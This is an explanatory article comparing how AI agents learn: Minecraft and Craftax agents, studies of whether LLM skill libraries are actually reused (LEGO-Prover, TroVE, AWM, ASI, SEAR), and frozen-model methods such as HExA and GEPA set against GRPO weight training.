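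This training used no human recordings, but the designers supplied some knowledge of the game through the 12 rewards, which mark the route to a diamond. The agent still has to learn how to get from one item to the next, including how many logs or stones it needs. The networks also didn't learn from the reward alone. In tests on 14 tasks from several domains, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on training the world model to reconstruct the agent's observations.

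### Two results on different scales

Comparing the diamond results of Voyager and DreamerV3 doesn't mean much, because the agents had different tasks. Either can look better depending on the measure. Voyager made a diamond tool in one run out of three, while DreamerV3 found a diamond in one episode out of 250, but every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond at some point.

Voyager and DreamerV3 differ most in their actions. Voyager works through Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft bots, and functions that Wang, Xie and colleagues wrote on top of it. One call to `mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3)` finds three blocks of stone within 32 blocks of the bot, takes the bot there, digs them up and collects them. DreamerV3 chooses movements and turns 20 times a second. At that rate, the 20 minutes an experienced player needs to get a diamond amount to 24,000 decisions. DreamerV3's interface is somewhat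 easier than a keyboard and mouse, since the agent can craft an item with one action and doesn't have to hold a key down for long to break a block.

Mineflayer also gives Voyager the names of nearby blocks and creatures, which DreamerV3 has to learn to recognise from images. GPT-4's training already covered much of what people have written about Minecraft, including its recipes. Voyager's goal is to find as many different things as possible, while DreamerV3 is rewarded for only 12 items. When Voyager's bot dies, it comes back to life with its inventory, whereas death ends DreamerV3's episode.

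Wang, Xie and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that work from pixels, because they wanted to test GPT-4, not to solve perception or motor control. Hafner and colleagues note that Voyager relies on a scripting layer built specifically for Minecraft.

An earlier experiment with LLM agents, reported in *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the interface matters a great deal. Models that wrote code for high-level commands crafted complex items more than half the time. With low-level controls, the same approach succeeded only 70 percent of the time on basic items and never made a complex one. Success rates can also vary widely between agents that have skill libraries. *Odyssey* (2024) reports that another such agent for Minecraft obtained diamonds within five minutes in 21.7 percent of attempts and within ten minutes in 92.5 percent. Comparing a library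 with a single trained policy would require giving both the same observations and actions, so these results don't show that the *Odyssey* agent is 200 times better than DreamerV3 at learning to play.

### Written descriptions, trained controllers

SCALAR comes closer to such a test. Craftax is a survival game on a two-dimensional grid, in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights. The simpler version, Craftax-Classic, has one map and at least one diamond. The full game has nine floors, and to reach the Gnomish Mines an agent must kill eight orcs in the dungeon above them. Both SCALAR and the end-to-end agents get the same symbolic description of the game, with inventory counts, a small map of the surroundings and the positions of important objects, and they choose from the same low-level actions.

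Each skill in SCALAR's library has a written description and a controller. The description lists the skill's preconditions (what must be true before it starts) and its effects (what it produces and uses up). To make an iron pickaxe, for example, the agent needs a crafting table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and enough wood, coal and iron. The controller, which is the inner policy of an option, is a network that chooses the agent's movements and other actions.

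An LLM reads the game's manual and proposes the skills. The system rejects proposals that the agent cannot reach using earlier skills and proposals whose effects it can already achieve. For the diamond task, 8 of 12 proposals remained. The LLM also writes code that detects when a skill has succeeded and rewards the controller. A conventional planner then orders the skills by matching the effects of one to the preconditions of the next.

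To train a new skill, the agent first carries out the earlier skills that lead up to it. The controllers learn through PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that uses a critic. The earlier controllers also keep training, and they get credit for what happens after they finish. Otherwise, a controller could learn to get iron in a way that achieves the written effect, having iron, but leaves the agent nearly dead beside a monster.

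Once training produces some successes, the LLM compares up to ten successful trajectories with the written description and corrects any errors in the description. It needs the whole trajectory because the start and end alone can be misleading. Suppose a pickaxe takes three pieces of iron but the description asks for two. In a few lucky attempts, the agent starts with two, finds a third nearby and succeeds, so the start and end would suggest that two were enough. If the LLM changes the description, the system discards the partly trained controller and restarts training. The LLM can also revise a description from failures if training doesn't reach the required success rate.

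### SCALAR against single policies

Zabounidis and colleagues gave each method one billion frames, which takes about an hour on one H100 processor. The table shows selected success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. PQN is another reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike the feedforward networks, the recurrent and transformer networks have memory of earlier steps.

| Agent | Diamond (Classic) | Enter dungeon (full game) | Enter Gnomish Mines (full game) |
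|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, feedforward | 35.4 | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| PPO, transformer | 31.5 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| PQN, recurrent | 46.9 | 92.5 | 0.0 |
| SCALAR, feedforward | 88.2 | 58.4 | 9.1 |
| – without saved states | 88.2 | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| – also without corrections | 67.3 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| SCALAR, transformer | 45.0 | 85.2 | 8.2 |

SCALAR's feedforward version found diamonds almost twice as often as the best end-to-end agent, the recurrent PQN. It also reached the Gnomish Mines, which no end-to-end agent did. The advantage on diamonds depends heavily on the network, since the transformer version beat PPO with a transformer by only 13.5 points and scored slightly below PQN.

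The "saved states" in the table let the agent resume from the point where a new skill begins instead of repeating the earlier skills. They made no difference to collecting diamonds, but without them the feedforward version's success rate in the Gnomish Mines fell from 9.1 to 1.3 percent. The end-to-end agents had no saved states. SCALAR's transformer version had none either and still reached the mines 8.2 percent of the time, so saved states cannot explain all of SCALAR's advantage there.

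The reward is a more serious difference. The end-to-end agents received the same reward for every achievement in the game, including making swords that are useless for getting diamonds, while SCALAR trained only the skills its plan needed. The comparison does not include a single policy rewarded only for those steps. Such a policy might close much of the gap, and without it we cannot separate the benefit of separate skills from the benefit of concentrating on the right goals. The frame budget also does not account for LLM use.

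Concentrating on one goal hurt SCALAR's agents in the dungeon. They skipped fights on the surface because entering the dungeon doesn't require them. The end-to-end agents received rewards for those fights, and Zabounidis and colleagues think the practice helped them survive in the dungeon.

### When a skill's description is wrong

In SCALAR, the LLM's first descriptions specified 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron to gather before going for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Without corrections, the agent still found diamonds in 67.3 percent of episodes, more than any end-to-end agent, but it spent much of its training collecting materials it didn't need.

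Zabounidis and colleagues changed one recipe at a time and measured how often the agents still found a diamond. Setting the required amount too low was much worse than setting it too high.

| Changed recipe | PPO | SCALAR, old descriptions | SCALAR, corrected descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron | 5.1 | 5.4 | 86.1 |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8 | 61.0 | 81.8 |
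| Iron sword needs 3 iron | 3.1 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Crafting table needs 3 wood | 32.8 | 0.7 | 86.7 |

When the crafting table needed one more piece of wood, SCALAR with its old descriptions almost never succeeded. The table comes early in the plan, so the outdated description blocked every later step. This change barely affected PPO, but PPO isn't robust in general. It did very badly when the iron sword required more materials, probably because it had learned to make swords for reward and now used its iron on them. SCALAR didn't make swords, so this change didn't affect it.

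Correcting the descriptions brought success back to between 81.8 and 87.0 percent. A single policy has no written recipe for a crafting table that could be edited, so it would have to learn the new recipe through more training. But SCALAR's repair works only for facts that its fixed vocabulary can express, such as having two pieces of iron or standing near a table.

A mistake in Voyager's code can produce an error message that GPT-4 uses to repair the code. This works well for a missing plank, but less well when the self-check wrongly accepts a result or when the bug appears only in another situation, as in `craftWoodenPlanks`. Voyager also does not have to learn to walk or dig, because people have already programmed those actions. In SCALAR, the LLM supplies the steps, and the agent learns the movements through reinforcement learning. DreamerV3 learns both, guided by its 12 rewards. A later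 agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) gets more help with the steps than DreamerV3 does. It learns from recordings of human players, then follows a sequence of prompts through the intermediate tasks to a diamond.

SCALAR's library is also only partly readable. A person can look up when the dungeon skill can start and what it should achieve, but not how its controller behaves. The feedforward controller explores by running away from monsters, which works on open ground but makes it go back and forth in the dungeon's narrow corridors.

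## Whether stored skills are reused

Systems that build skill libraries also write extra programs, test them, repair the ones that fail and try again, which can itself raise a score. Voyager compared the same agent with and without its library, but researchers have often compared a library system with a plain model that did none of this extra work. A higher score in such a comparison doesn't show that the agent reused any stored skill.

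### Other causes of a higher score

A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts has an 18 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 independent attempts, and a 70 percent chance in 60. If a program can recognise a correct solution, a system that makes more attempts will solve more problems without learning anything. Self-correction can further increase the number solved, because an attempt that starts from the last error message may do better than a fresh one.

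When no program can check the answers, a system can generate several and choose the most common. If a model gets a question right 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, any single answer is probably wrong, but the most common of 15 answers will usually be correct.

In direct reuse, an agent calls a stored skill or copies it unchanged while solving a later task. In indirect reuse, which also depends on the library, the agent reads the skill as an example and borrows its approach to write something new. A skill used only in the task that produced it is just one step of that solution and has not been reused.

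### Direct reuse in mathematics

LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It starts from a problem and a proof in ordinary English. Its prover splits the proof into steps, requests lemmas (small results that help to prove larger ones), fetches similar lemmas from the library, and writes the formal proof. Its evolver proves the requested lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. Given up to 100 attempts at each problem in miniF2F, an olympiad-level set, LEGO-Prover solved more problems than earlier methods did. The designers credited its growing library of reusable lemmas.

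In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for those lemmas in the finished proofs, using the designers' records of the successful attempts. They counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in two solutions, twice if it appeared in three, and so on. They searched for the lemma's exact text and then for its name alone, in case the model had changed a comment or some wording.

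LEGO-Prover had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them, about 6 percent, appeared in the prompts that led to the 495 solutions. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. A looser search by name found six lemmas that each appeared in two solutions, and no lemma appeared in three.

These records don't cover the evolver's work, and a search for exact text or names can't detect indirect reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore ran a version of LEGO-Prover in which each problem had its own library, so nothing could pass between problems. With 50 attempts at each of 12 problems, this version solved one fewer than the normal version. They suggest that self-correction explains most of the system's success, because the evolver tries again to prove lemmas that Isabelle has rejected. Twelve problems are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from sharing, and they give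 a shared library less to draw on than the full set would.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also examined TroVE, which writes Python programs to answer mathematical word problems and has no way to check its answers. For each problem, it generates 15 programs and picks the most common answer. Five of the programs ignore the library, five include a new helper function that the library can store, and five import a stored function. When the researchers ran TroVE on 3,201 test questions from the MATH dataset, its libraries ended up with 15 functions. Correct programs reused two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

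They then stopped TroVE from importing functions but kept the number of programs at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including number theory, where it went from 25.8 to 29.0 percent. They attribute TroVE's original gains to voting. However, both versions voted among 15 answers, so the experiment shows that importing functions didn't help but doesn't measure how much voting did. The dataset may also be a poor test of reuse, because its questions vary widely and standard Python libraries already contain much of the code their solutions would share.

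### LEGO-Prover at equal computing cost

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) re-examined LEGO-Prover with newer models and a test for indirect reuse. The test measured the share of a lemma's words and symbols that would have to change for the lemma to appear inside a proof, ignoring anything the proof adds in between. For example, if 15 of a lemma's 20 words and symbols occur in the proof in the same order, the share is 5/20, or 25 percent.

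Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's prompts with other lemmas that the system had written but not retrieved. The retrieved lemmas resembled individual proofs more closely, so the model did use the lemmas in its prompt. But when the researchers looked for lemmas that resembled the proofs of at least two problems, the retrieved ones did no better than the others. They also searched for exact copies. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared in more than one proof. LEGO-Prover seems to write lemmas so specific that each is useful for only one problem.

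The baseline in these experiments was Draft-Sketch-Prove, which has the model turn the English proof directly into Isabelle code and keeps no library. The LEGO-Prover paper had given both systems the same number of attempts, but one LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, because the prover works in two stages and the evolver runs alongside it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

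| Model and share of test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20 percent | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10 percent | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10 percent | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover leads Draft-Sketch-Prove by 4 to 8 points at equal attempts, but at equal cost the lead shrinks to less than a point or becomes a deficit. Equal cost gave LEGO-Prover only four to nine attempts per problem with these models, which may be too few for a library to become useful. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also let LEGO-Prover finish and gave Draft-Sketch-Prove extra attempts to match the cost, though they couldn't afford enough of them with o3-mini. Draft-Sketch-Prove stayed well ahead with GPT-4o-mini and was about level with GPT-4o.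 The small subsets also gave LEGO-Prover fewer problems in which to reuse a lemma, but it lost on the full test set even at equal attempts.

DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own Python functions, may be a similar case. According to Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, its designers reported leading results on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, but found little direct reuse of its functions. The designers allowed every agent 20 steps, regardless of how much computing each step used. Extra computing could explain DynaSaur's lead, though Berlot-Attwell and colleagues didn't test this.

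### Websites, where tasks repeat

Agents have more chances to reuse stored skills on websites, because almost every purchase in an online shop starts at the same search box. The WebArena benchmark includes a simulated shop, a forum and a map. Many of its 812 tasks share a template and differ only in details such as the product's name.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, AWM, that stores routines, called workflows, as text. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the model extracts workflows and replaces specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The workflows are included in the agent's prompt from then on. One early workflow was for finding a place on the map by name, and a later one extended it to look up the place's zip code.

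With GPT-4, AWM completed 35.5 percent of the tasks and took 5.9 steps on average. A standard agent with the same text view of the pages completed 15.0 percent and took 7.9 steps. A version of the standard agent that also saw the pages' HTML completed 23.5 percent, so AWM led the best standard agent by 12 percentage points. AWM makes one scored attempt at each task, so repeated attempts can't explain its lead.

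To test how much of AWM's gain came from near-identical tasks, Wang, Mao and colleagues ran it on 197 tasks that all came from different templates. It completed 33.2 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for the standard agent with the same view. This lead of 12.7 points was smaller than the 20.5 points on the full benchmark, but most of the gain remained without repeated templates.

The workflows probably helped mainly as examples. A simpler version of AWM, which stored whole sequences of actions from past tasks without generalising them, did just as well on WebArena (35.6 percent). On Mind2Web, which scores each step of a task separately, the agent got 45.1 percent of steps right with workflows written as code and 45.4 percent with workflows written as plain text. When Wang, Mao and colleagues also turned the workflows into functions, the agent called one in only 18.5 percent of tasks, and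 the share of correct steps rose by just 1.3 points. Functions can also be too rigid for a website. For example, a function for booking flights might enter "New York" and move on without choosing an airport from the site's pop-up list.

Agent Skill Induction (ASI) relies more heavily on functions. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had a model write Python functions from successful attempts and test each one before storing it. To test a function, the model rewrites the original attempt to call it and removes any ordinary actions after the last call. Otherwise, an attempt that ended by sending the user the correct answer would pass even if the function did nothing. After the shortened attempt runs, the agent finishes the task. ASI stores the function if the model judges the task complete and every function call has changed the page.

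The table compares three agents on WebArena, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Agent | Tasks completed (percent) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 32.7 | 5.6 |
| AWM (text) | 36.3 | 5.9 |
| ASI (tested functions) | 40.4 | 5.0 |

ASI leads AWM by 4.1 points, but AWM's skills are both untested and written as text. An experiment on the shopping site separates the effects of these two differences. Untested text skills in the prompt gave a success rate of 32.6 percent, tested skills rewritten as text gave 39.0 percent, and tested skills that the agent could call as functions gave 40.1 percent. Testing therefore added 6.4 points, and being able to call the skills added 1.1. AWM reached 34.8 percent on the same site in the main results, and using that figure as the baseline would reduce the benefit of testing to 4.2 points. Tested functions that the agent could read but not call gave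 only 36.4 percent, partly because the agent kept trying to call them.

Functions save more steps when a task repeats the same procedure. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested this with longer tasks, such as changing both the billing and the shipping address after a move. ASI changed the addresses in 4 steps and AWM in 27, while the agent without a library reached the 50-step limit before finishing. Each function call again counts as one step.

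The functions were less reliable on other websites. A function for searching a simulated shop also worked on the site of the retailer Target, but one for sorting products failed because it expected a drop-down menu and Target's site opens a sidebar. On ten map tasks moved to Google Maps, AWM's text workflows scored 100 percent and ASI's functions scored 93.3 percent, though ASI needed fewer steps (4.4 versus 6.2).

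### Counting reuse in robot control

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents reused their saved skills when writing control programs for robot arms. The agents use frozen models and get one or two hours per task to write, run and revise a program. After each task, they save code skills and written notes for later tasks. The hardest of the simulated task sets, RoboLab, has 105 tasks in cluttered scenes.

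Over the first half of RoboLab, three runs with Claude Opus 5 reused 202 different skills in 660 imports, or 3.3 imports per skill. Runs with the other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. The most popular tenth of skills accounted for 40 to 68 percent of all uses, and most skills in the libraries were never used. The popular skills were general. For example, one that grips a bowl by its rim appeared in 66 later programs.

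Wang, Li and colleagues also measured how much the libraries raised success rates, with the controls that the original LEGO-Prover comparison lacked. Each arm had two hours per RoboLab task. One arm split the time between three separate short attempts and kept the best program, another used it for a single long attempt, and the third used it for a single long attempt with the library the model had built on earlier tasks. The next table shows the success rates in percent.

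| Model | Best of three short attempts | One long attempt | One long attempt with library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |

For Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, the library helped more than extra attempts did. Kimi K3's score in the first column is very low because 90 percent of its short attempts ended before it had submitted a program. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with its own library than without one, but it scored 60.6 percent with the library written by Claude Opus 5 and 55.7 percent with Kimi K3's. The model and the time limit were the same, so the contents of the library must explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly saved ways of locating objects, with few checks on whether the robot had gripped them, and it kept reusing distances and thresholds that didn't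 suit the new scene.

Skill libraries seem to help most on tasks that a model fails alone, though chance exaggerates the difference. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of 160 household tasks, the two weakest models gained 33 and 39 points on tasks where they had scored below 50 percent without a library, but only 2 and 4 points on tasks they could already solve. Some of the low scores were bad luck and would have risen in any second run. Wang, Li and colleagues corrected for this across four task sets. Where a model had failed a task completely in two runs without a library, it had some success in 32.5 percent of cases when given a library and in 22.5 percent when run a third time without one. The library therefore added about 10 points on these tasks, only slightly more than the 8 or 9 points it added on tasks the model had already solved at least some of the time.

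A model that fails at almost everything gains little from the library, because it has few working skills to save. Across all combinations of model and task set, the library added an average of 12.0 points when the model scored between 30 and 80 percent without it, 3.0 points when the model scored lower, and 0.9 points when it scored higher.

Import counts don't measure all of a library's effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash never reused between 51 and 71 percent of its skills, yet its success rate on LIBERO-PRO was 18 points higher with a library. The model may have learned from reading the skills and notes. Copying doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the programs that copied the most text from the notes scored lower (75 percent) than those that copied none (87 percent).

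### When a stored skill repays its cost

A library lowers costs only if it saves more than the agent spends on creating and selecting skills, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out. For a single skill, this condition is

N × (p × s − r) > W + C

where N is the number of later tasks, p the probability that a task uses the skill, and s the saving per use. The cost of searching for the skill and showing it to the agent is r per task, W is the cost of writing it and C the cost of checking it.

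Suppose, for illustration, that writing a skill takes 3,000 tokens, checking it takes 5,000, and each use saves 1,000. If we ignore r, eight uses save as many tokens as it took to write and check the skill. Reaching eight uses takes about 40 tasks if one task in five uses the skill, and about 400 if one in fifty does.

Now let r be 50 tokens. The frequently used skill saves an average of 200 tokens per task, or 150 after subtracting r, and breaks even after 54 tasks. The rarely used skill saves an average of only 20 tokens per task, which is 30 less than r, so it never breaks even.

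Rejected skills increase the number of tokens a stored skill must save to make up for those used in creating it. In ASI, only 15.6 percent of new functions passed the test, or about one in six. If each stored skill has to make up for the tokens used on six candidates, the threshold rises from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, and even the frequently used skill needs 320 tasks to reach it.

Reuse in SEAR suggests that few skills would reach even the lower threshold of eight uses. If the top tenth of Claude Opus 5's 202 reused skills accounted for 40 percent of the 660 imports, those 20 skills had about 13 uses each and the others about two. A developer could avoid much of the waste by waiting until an agent has needed the same procedure several times before writing and checking a skill for it.

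However, a skill can be worth having after very few uses if it turns failures into successes. In one RoboLab task, the robot had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Kimi K3's program failed all ten tests without a library and passed all ten with a skill, taken from an earlier task, that grips a banana across its width. Suppose a developer values an extra success at 10,000 tokens and a skill raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Each use is then worth 5,000 tokens in addition to the 1,000 it saves, so a skill that took 8,000 tokens to create is worth having by its second use.

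## Improving a frozen model against training its weights

An agent with a frozen model can use a written lesson in its next attempt. Reinforcement learning usually needs many more attempts to change the agent's behaviour, but it may eventually improve the model more. HExA learns in text by building a skill library, and GEPA by rewriting prompts. Their designers compared each system with GRPO on the same model, and both improved faster per rollout than GRPO. With more training, however, GRPO far exceeded HExA's score, and GEPA's first author and other researchers now say that prompts alone typically cannot match weight training.

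### How HExA turns experiments into skills

In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tested HExA mainly on Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles they built. The agent chooses the position and size of a red ball, and a simulator shows what happens when it drops. On the catapult level, the red ball has to fling a green ball to a target, and the green ball has to stay in contact with the target for three seconds. Each puzzle has a seed, a number that determines the positions and sizes of its objects. The agent gets up to 25 turns, which it can use to try placements or to call tools that trace where the green ball would go.

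HExA has three parts. The actor, a frozen LLM, experiments and tries to solve the puzzle. The evolver, also an LLM, reads the actor's attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the skill library. The retriever copies the highest-scoring entries for the level into the actor's prompt at the start of each attempt. The evolver writes the first library from five attempts made without skills, then updates it after each of 17 rounds of three attempts. The library stays fixed while the agent is tested on 50 new seeds.

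The library holds skills and records of recurring mistakes. Each skill has a score based on the rewards of the attempts it came from. Each mistake record describes the failure, its likely cause and a correction. One catapult skill is titled "low drop height maximises range; binary-search y first". Its principle is that a drop height of about −0.5, on a scale from −5 to 5, gives the longest throw, and that a change of 0.25 moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. The agent should start at −0.5 and move toward 0 if the green ball goes too far.

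On one test seed the target was at 3.50. The agent dropped the red ball from −0.5, and the green ball landed at 4.78. By the rule, raising the drop to 0 should have shortened the throw by 3 to 4 units, but the throw shortened by 5.7 and the green ball landed behind the catapult. Other skills in the library describe such "cliffs", where a small change has a large effect, and recommend trying the midpoint. The agent then tried −0.25, and the green ball landed at 3.29, close enough to solve the puzzle in six turns.

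### What the skills added

The table shows success rates in percent on the two hardest levels. ReAct is the plain agent. It alternates between reasoning and using tools, and has no memory of other puzzles. Episodic RAG retrieves records of similar past attempts instead of skills.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6, catapult | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pass the Parcel | GPT-6 Astra, catapult | GPT-6 Astra, Pass the Parcel |
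|---|---|---|---|---|
| One placement, no experiments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| ReAct | 11.0 | 20.0 | 92 | 56 |
| Episodic RAG | 62.9 | 60.0 | – | – |
| HExA | 82.7 | 96.0 | 100 | 76 |

The library greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance. Much of the gain came from raw records of past attempts, and distilling those attempts into skills added another 20 points on the catapult and 36 on Pass the Parcel.

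GPT-6 Astra fails at these levels without HExA, as Chandra and colleagues emphasise, but only when it cannot experiment. With the tools but no skills, it solved 46 of 50 catapult puzzles. Adding the skill library brought this to all 50 and cut the average number of turns from 14.9 to 6.3. On Pass the Parcel, the library increased the number of puzzles solved by ten.

Experiments still helped when the model had the skill library. With the library and 25 turns to think but no feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 42 percent of catapult puzzles and 48 percent of Pass the Parcel. When it could try placements and was told only whether each one worked, it solved 90 percent of both. With the full set of tools, it solved 86 and 96 percent, respectively. These were mostly single runs, but they suggest that the library narrows the search and that even very simple feedback is then enough to finish it.

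Some of this knowledge also transfers to new levels. The evolver combined the libraries from three easier levels with a description of the catapult level, without seeing any catapult attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then solved 44 percent of catapult puzzles, compared with 11 percent for ReAct. This gain is a little under half of the gain from a library built on the catapult level itself.

Building the catapult library took about 4.9 million tokens. At test time, HExA used about 39,000 fewer tokens per puzzle than ReAct, so the savings would offset the tokens used to build the library after about 125 puzzles, without counting the benefit of the extra successes.

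### The same small model, trained with GRPO

Chandra and colleagues also compared HExA with GRPO on two easier levels, using Qwen2.5-3B. In Down to Earth, the agent has to get a green ball past a platform to the floor, and in Two Body Problem it has to push a green ball into a blue one. In the HExA arm, the 3B model was both actor and evolver, so no stronger model supplied advice. In the two GRPO arms, the same model acted, and GRPO updated its weights using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. One GRPO arm had no skills, while the other had HExA's finished library at the start of every prompt.

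Each GRPO epoch used four rollouts for each of 50 training seeds, or 200 rollouts in total. HExA's schedule adds up to 56 attempts, though Chandra and colleagues give the total as 51. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Epoch | GRPO rollouts so far | Down to Earth, no skills | Down to Earth, with skills | Two Body Problem, no skills | Two Body Problem, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
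| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 16 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| 3 | 600 | 18 | 4 | 20 | 22 |
| 4 | 800 | 54 | 38 | 26 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 44 | 22 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 100 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 100 | 86 | 48 | 100 |
| 9 | 1,800 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

HExA reached 23.3 percent on Down to Earth and 12.0 percent on Two Body Problem. Chandra and colleagues compare these scores with GRPO's after one epoch (20 and 6 percent), because both methods had then seen about 50 seeds. Matching the number of rollouts instead would have favoured HExA, not GRPO as they argue, because GRPO had already used 200 rollouts, more than HExA had. They estimate that GRPO caught up with HExA after 3.2 epochs on one level and 1.5 on the other, which is about 640 and 300 rollouts, or roughly 11 and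 5 times as many as HExA used.

HExA's lead after one epoch partly reflects a higher starting score. Without skills, the 3B model solved 8.3 and 7.3 percent of puzzles in HExA's tests, but 6 and 4 percent in GRPO's. HExA therefore gained 15.0 and 4.7 points, compared with 14 and 2 for GRPO's first epoch. Each arm used 50 test puzzles, so one puzzle is worth two points, and each GRPO result comes from a single training run. The arms also used different test seeds and different ways of sampling the model's answers. Differences between the set-ups clearly affect the scores, because the untrained model with HExA's finished library solved only 10 and 4 percent of puzzles in GRPO's tests, less than half of what it solved with the same library in HExA's.

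Comparing HExA with GRPO's later epochs is unfair to HExA in turn, because HExA stopped after 56 attempts while GRPO continued to 2,000. Those epochs do show that the 3B model could solve every test puzzle, which it had not done with its written skills. A longer HExA run might have closed some of the gap, but Chandra and colleagues report that skill libraries eventually stop improving. When GPT-6 Astra built its library for Pass the Parcel, its success rate during training levelled off near 67 percent after the first round and ended at 71 percent.

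Putting the library in GRPO's prompts had mixed effects. On Two Body Problem, the arm with skills reached 100 percent by the fourth epoch, while the arm without them never passed 56 percent. On Down to Earth, the skills delayed success. With one run per arm, either result could be largely due to chance. The experiments did not test GRPO on the two hardest levels, where it might have had few successes to learn from.

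### GEPA rewrites prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve a frozen model by editing the prompts of a fixed pipeline. It builds no skill library, so every task gets the same instructions and no skills are retrieved. One of its pipelines answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model summarises the results of a first search, writes a second search query, and eventually answers the question, with a separate prompt for each step.

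GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts for the pipeline, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a candidate and runs it on three training tasks.
2. An LLM reads one step's prompt, what happened in the runs, the scores and any written feedback, and then rewrites that prompt.
3. The pipeline attempts the same three tasks with the new prompt.
4. If the score improves, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and tests it on a separate validation set.

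The original prompt for the second search query was a single line. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini is a page of instructions for finding what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

GEPA chooses which candidate to change next by comparing candidates on each validation task. Suppose candidate A solves tasks 1 and 2, B solves only task 3, and C solves only task 1. A has the best average, but working only on A would lose whatever B's prompts get right about task 3. GEPA keeps A and B and drops C, because A solves task 1 as well as task 2. It then picks at random from the remaining candidates, called the Pareto front, choosing A twice as often as B because A leads on two tasks and B on one. Across four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4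 points, compared with 6.1 points from always changing the candidate with the best average.

*Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) extends the same loop to skills and tool descriptions. A failed coding task could then lead to a new skill, such as the paper's example of one for reproducing test failures.

### GEPA against GRPO

The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA and HoVer test searching across several articles, IFBench tests precise instruction-following, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking private details. The last two benchmarks test mathematics. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

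| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained an average of 2.4 points per thousand rollouts, compared with 0.15 for GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues' claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts. GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation, which only helps it choose between candidate prompts. It needed 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

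GRPO scored six points higher than GEPA on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition. That is a difference of nine correct answers in 150 attempts at 30 problems. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math amounts to less than one question.

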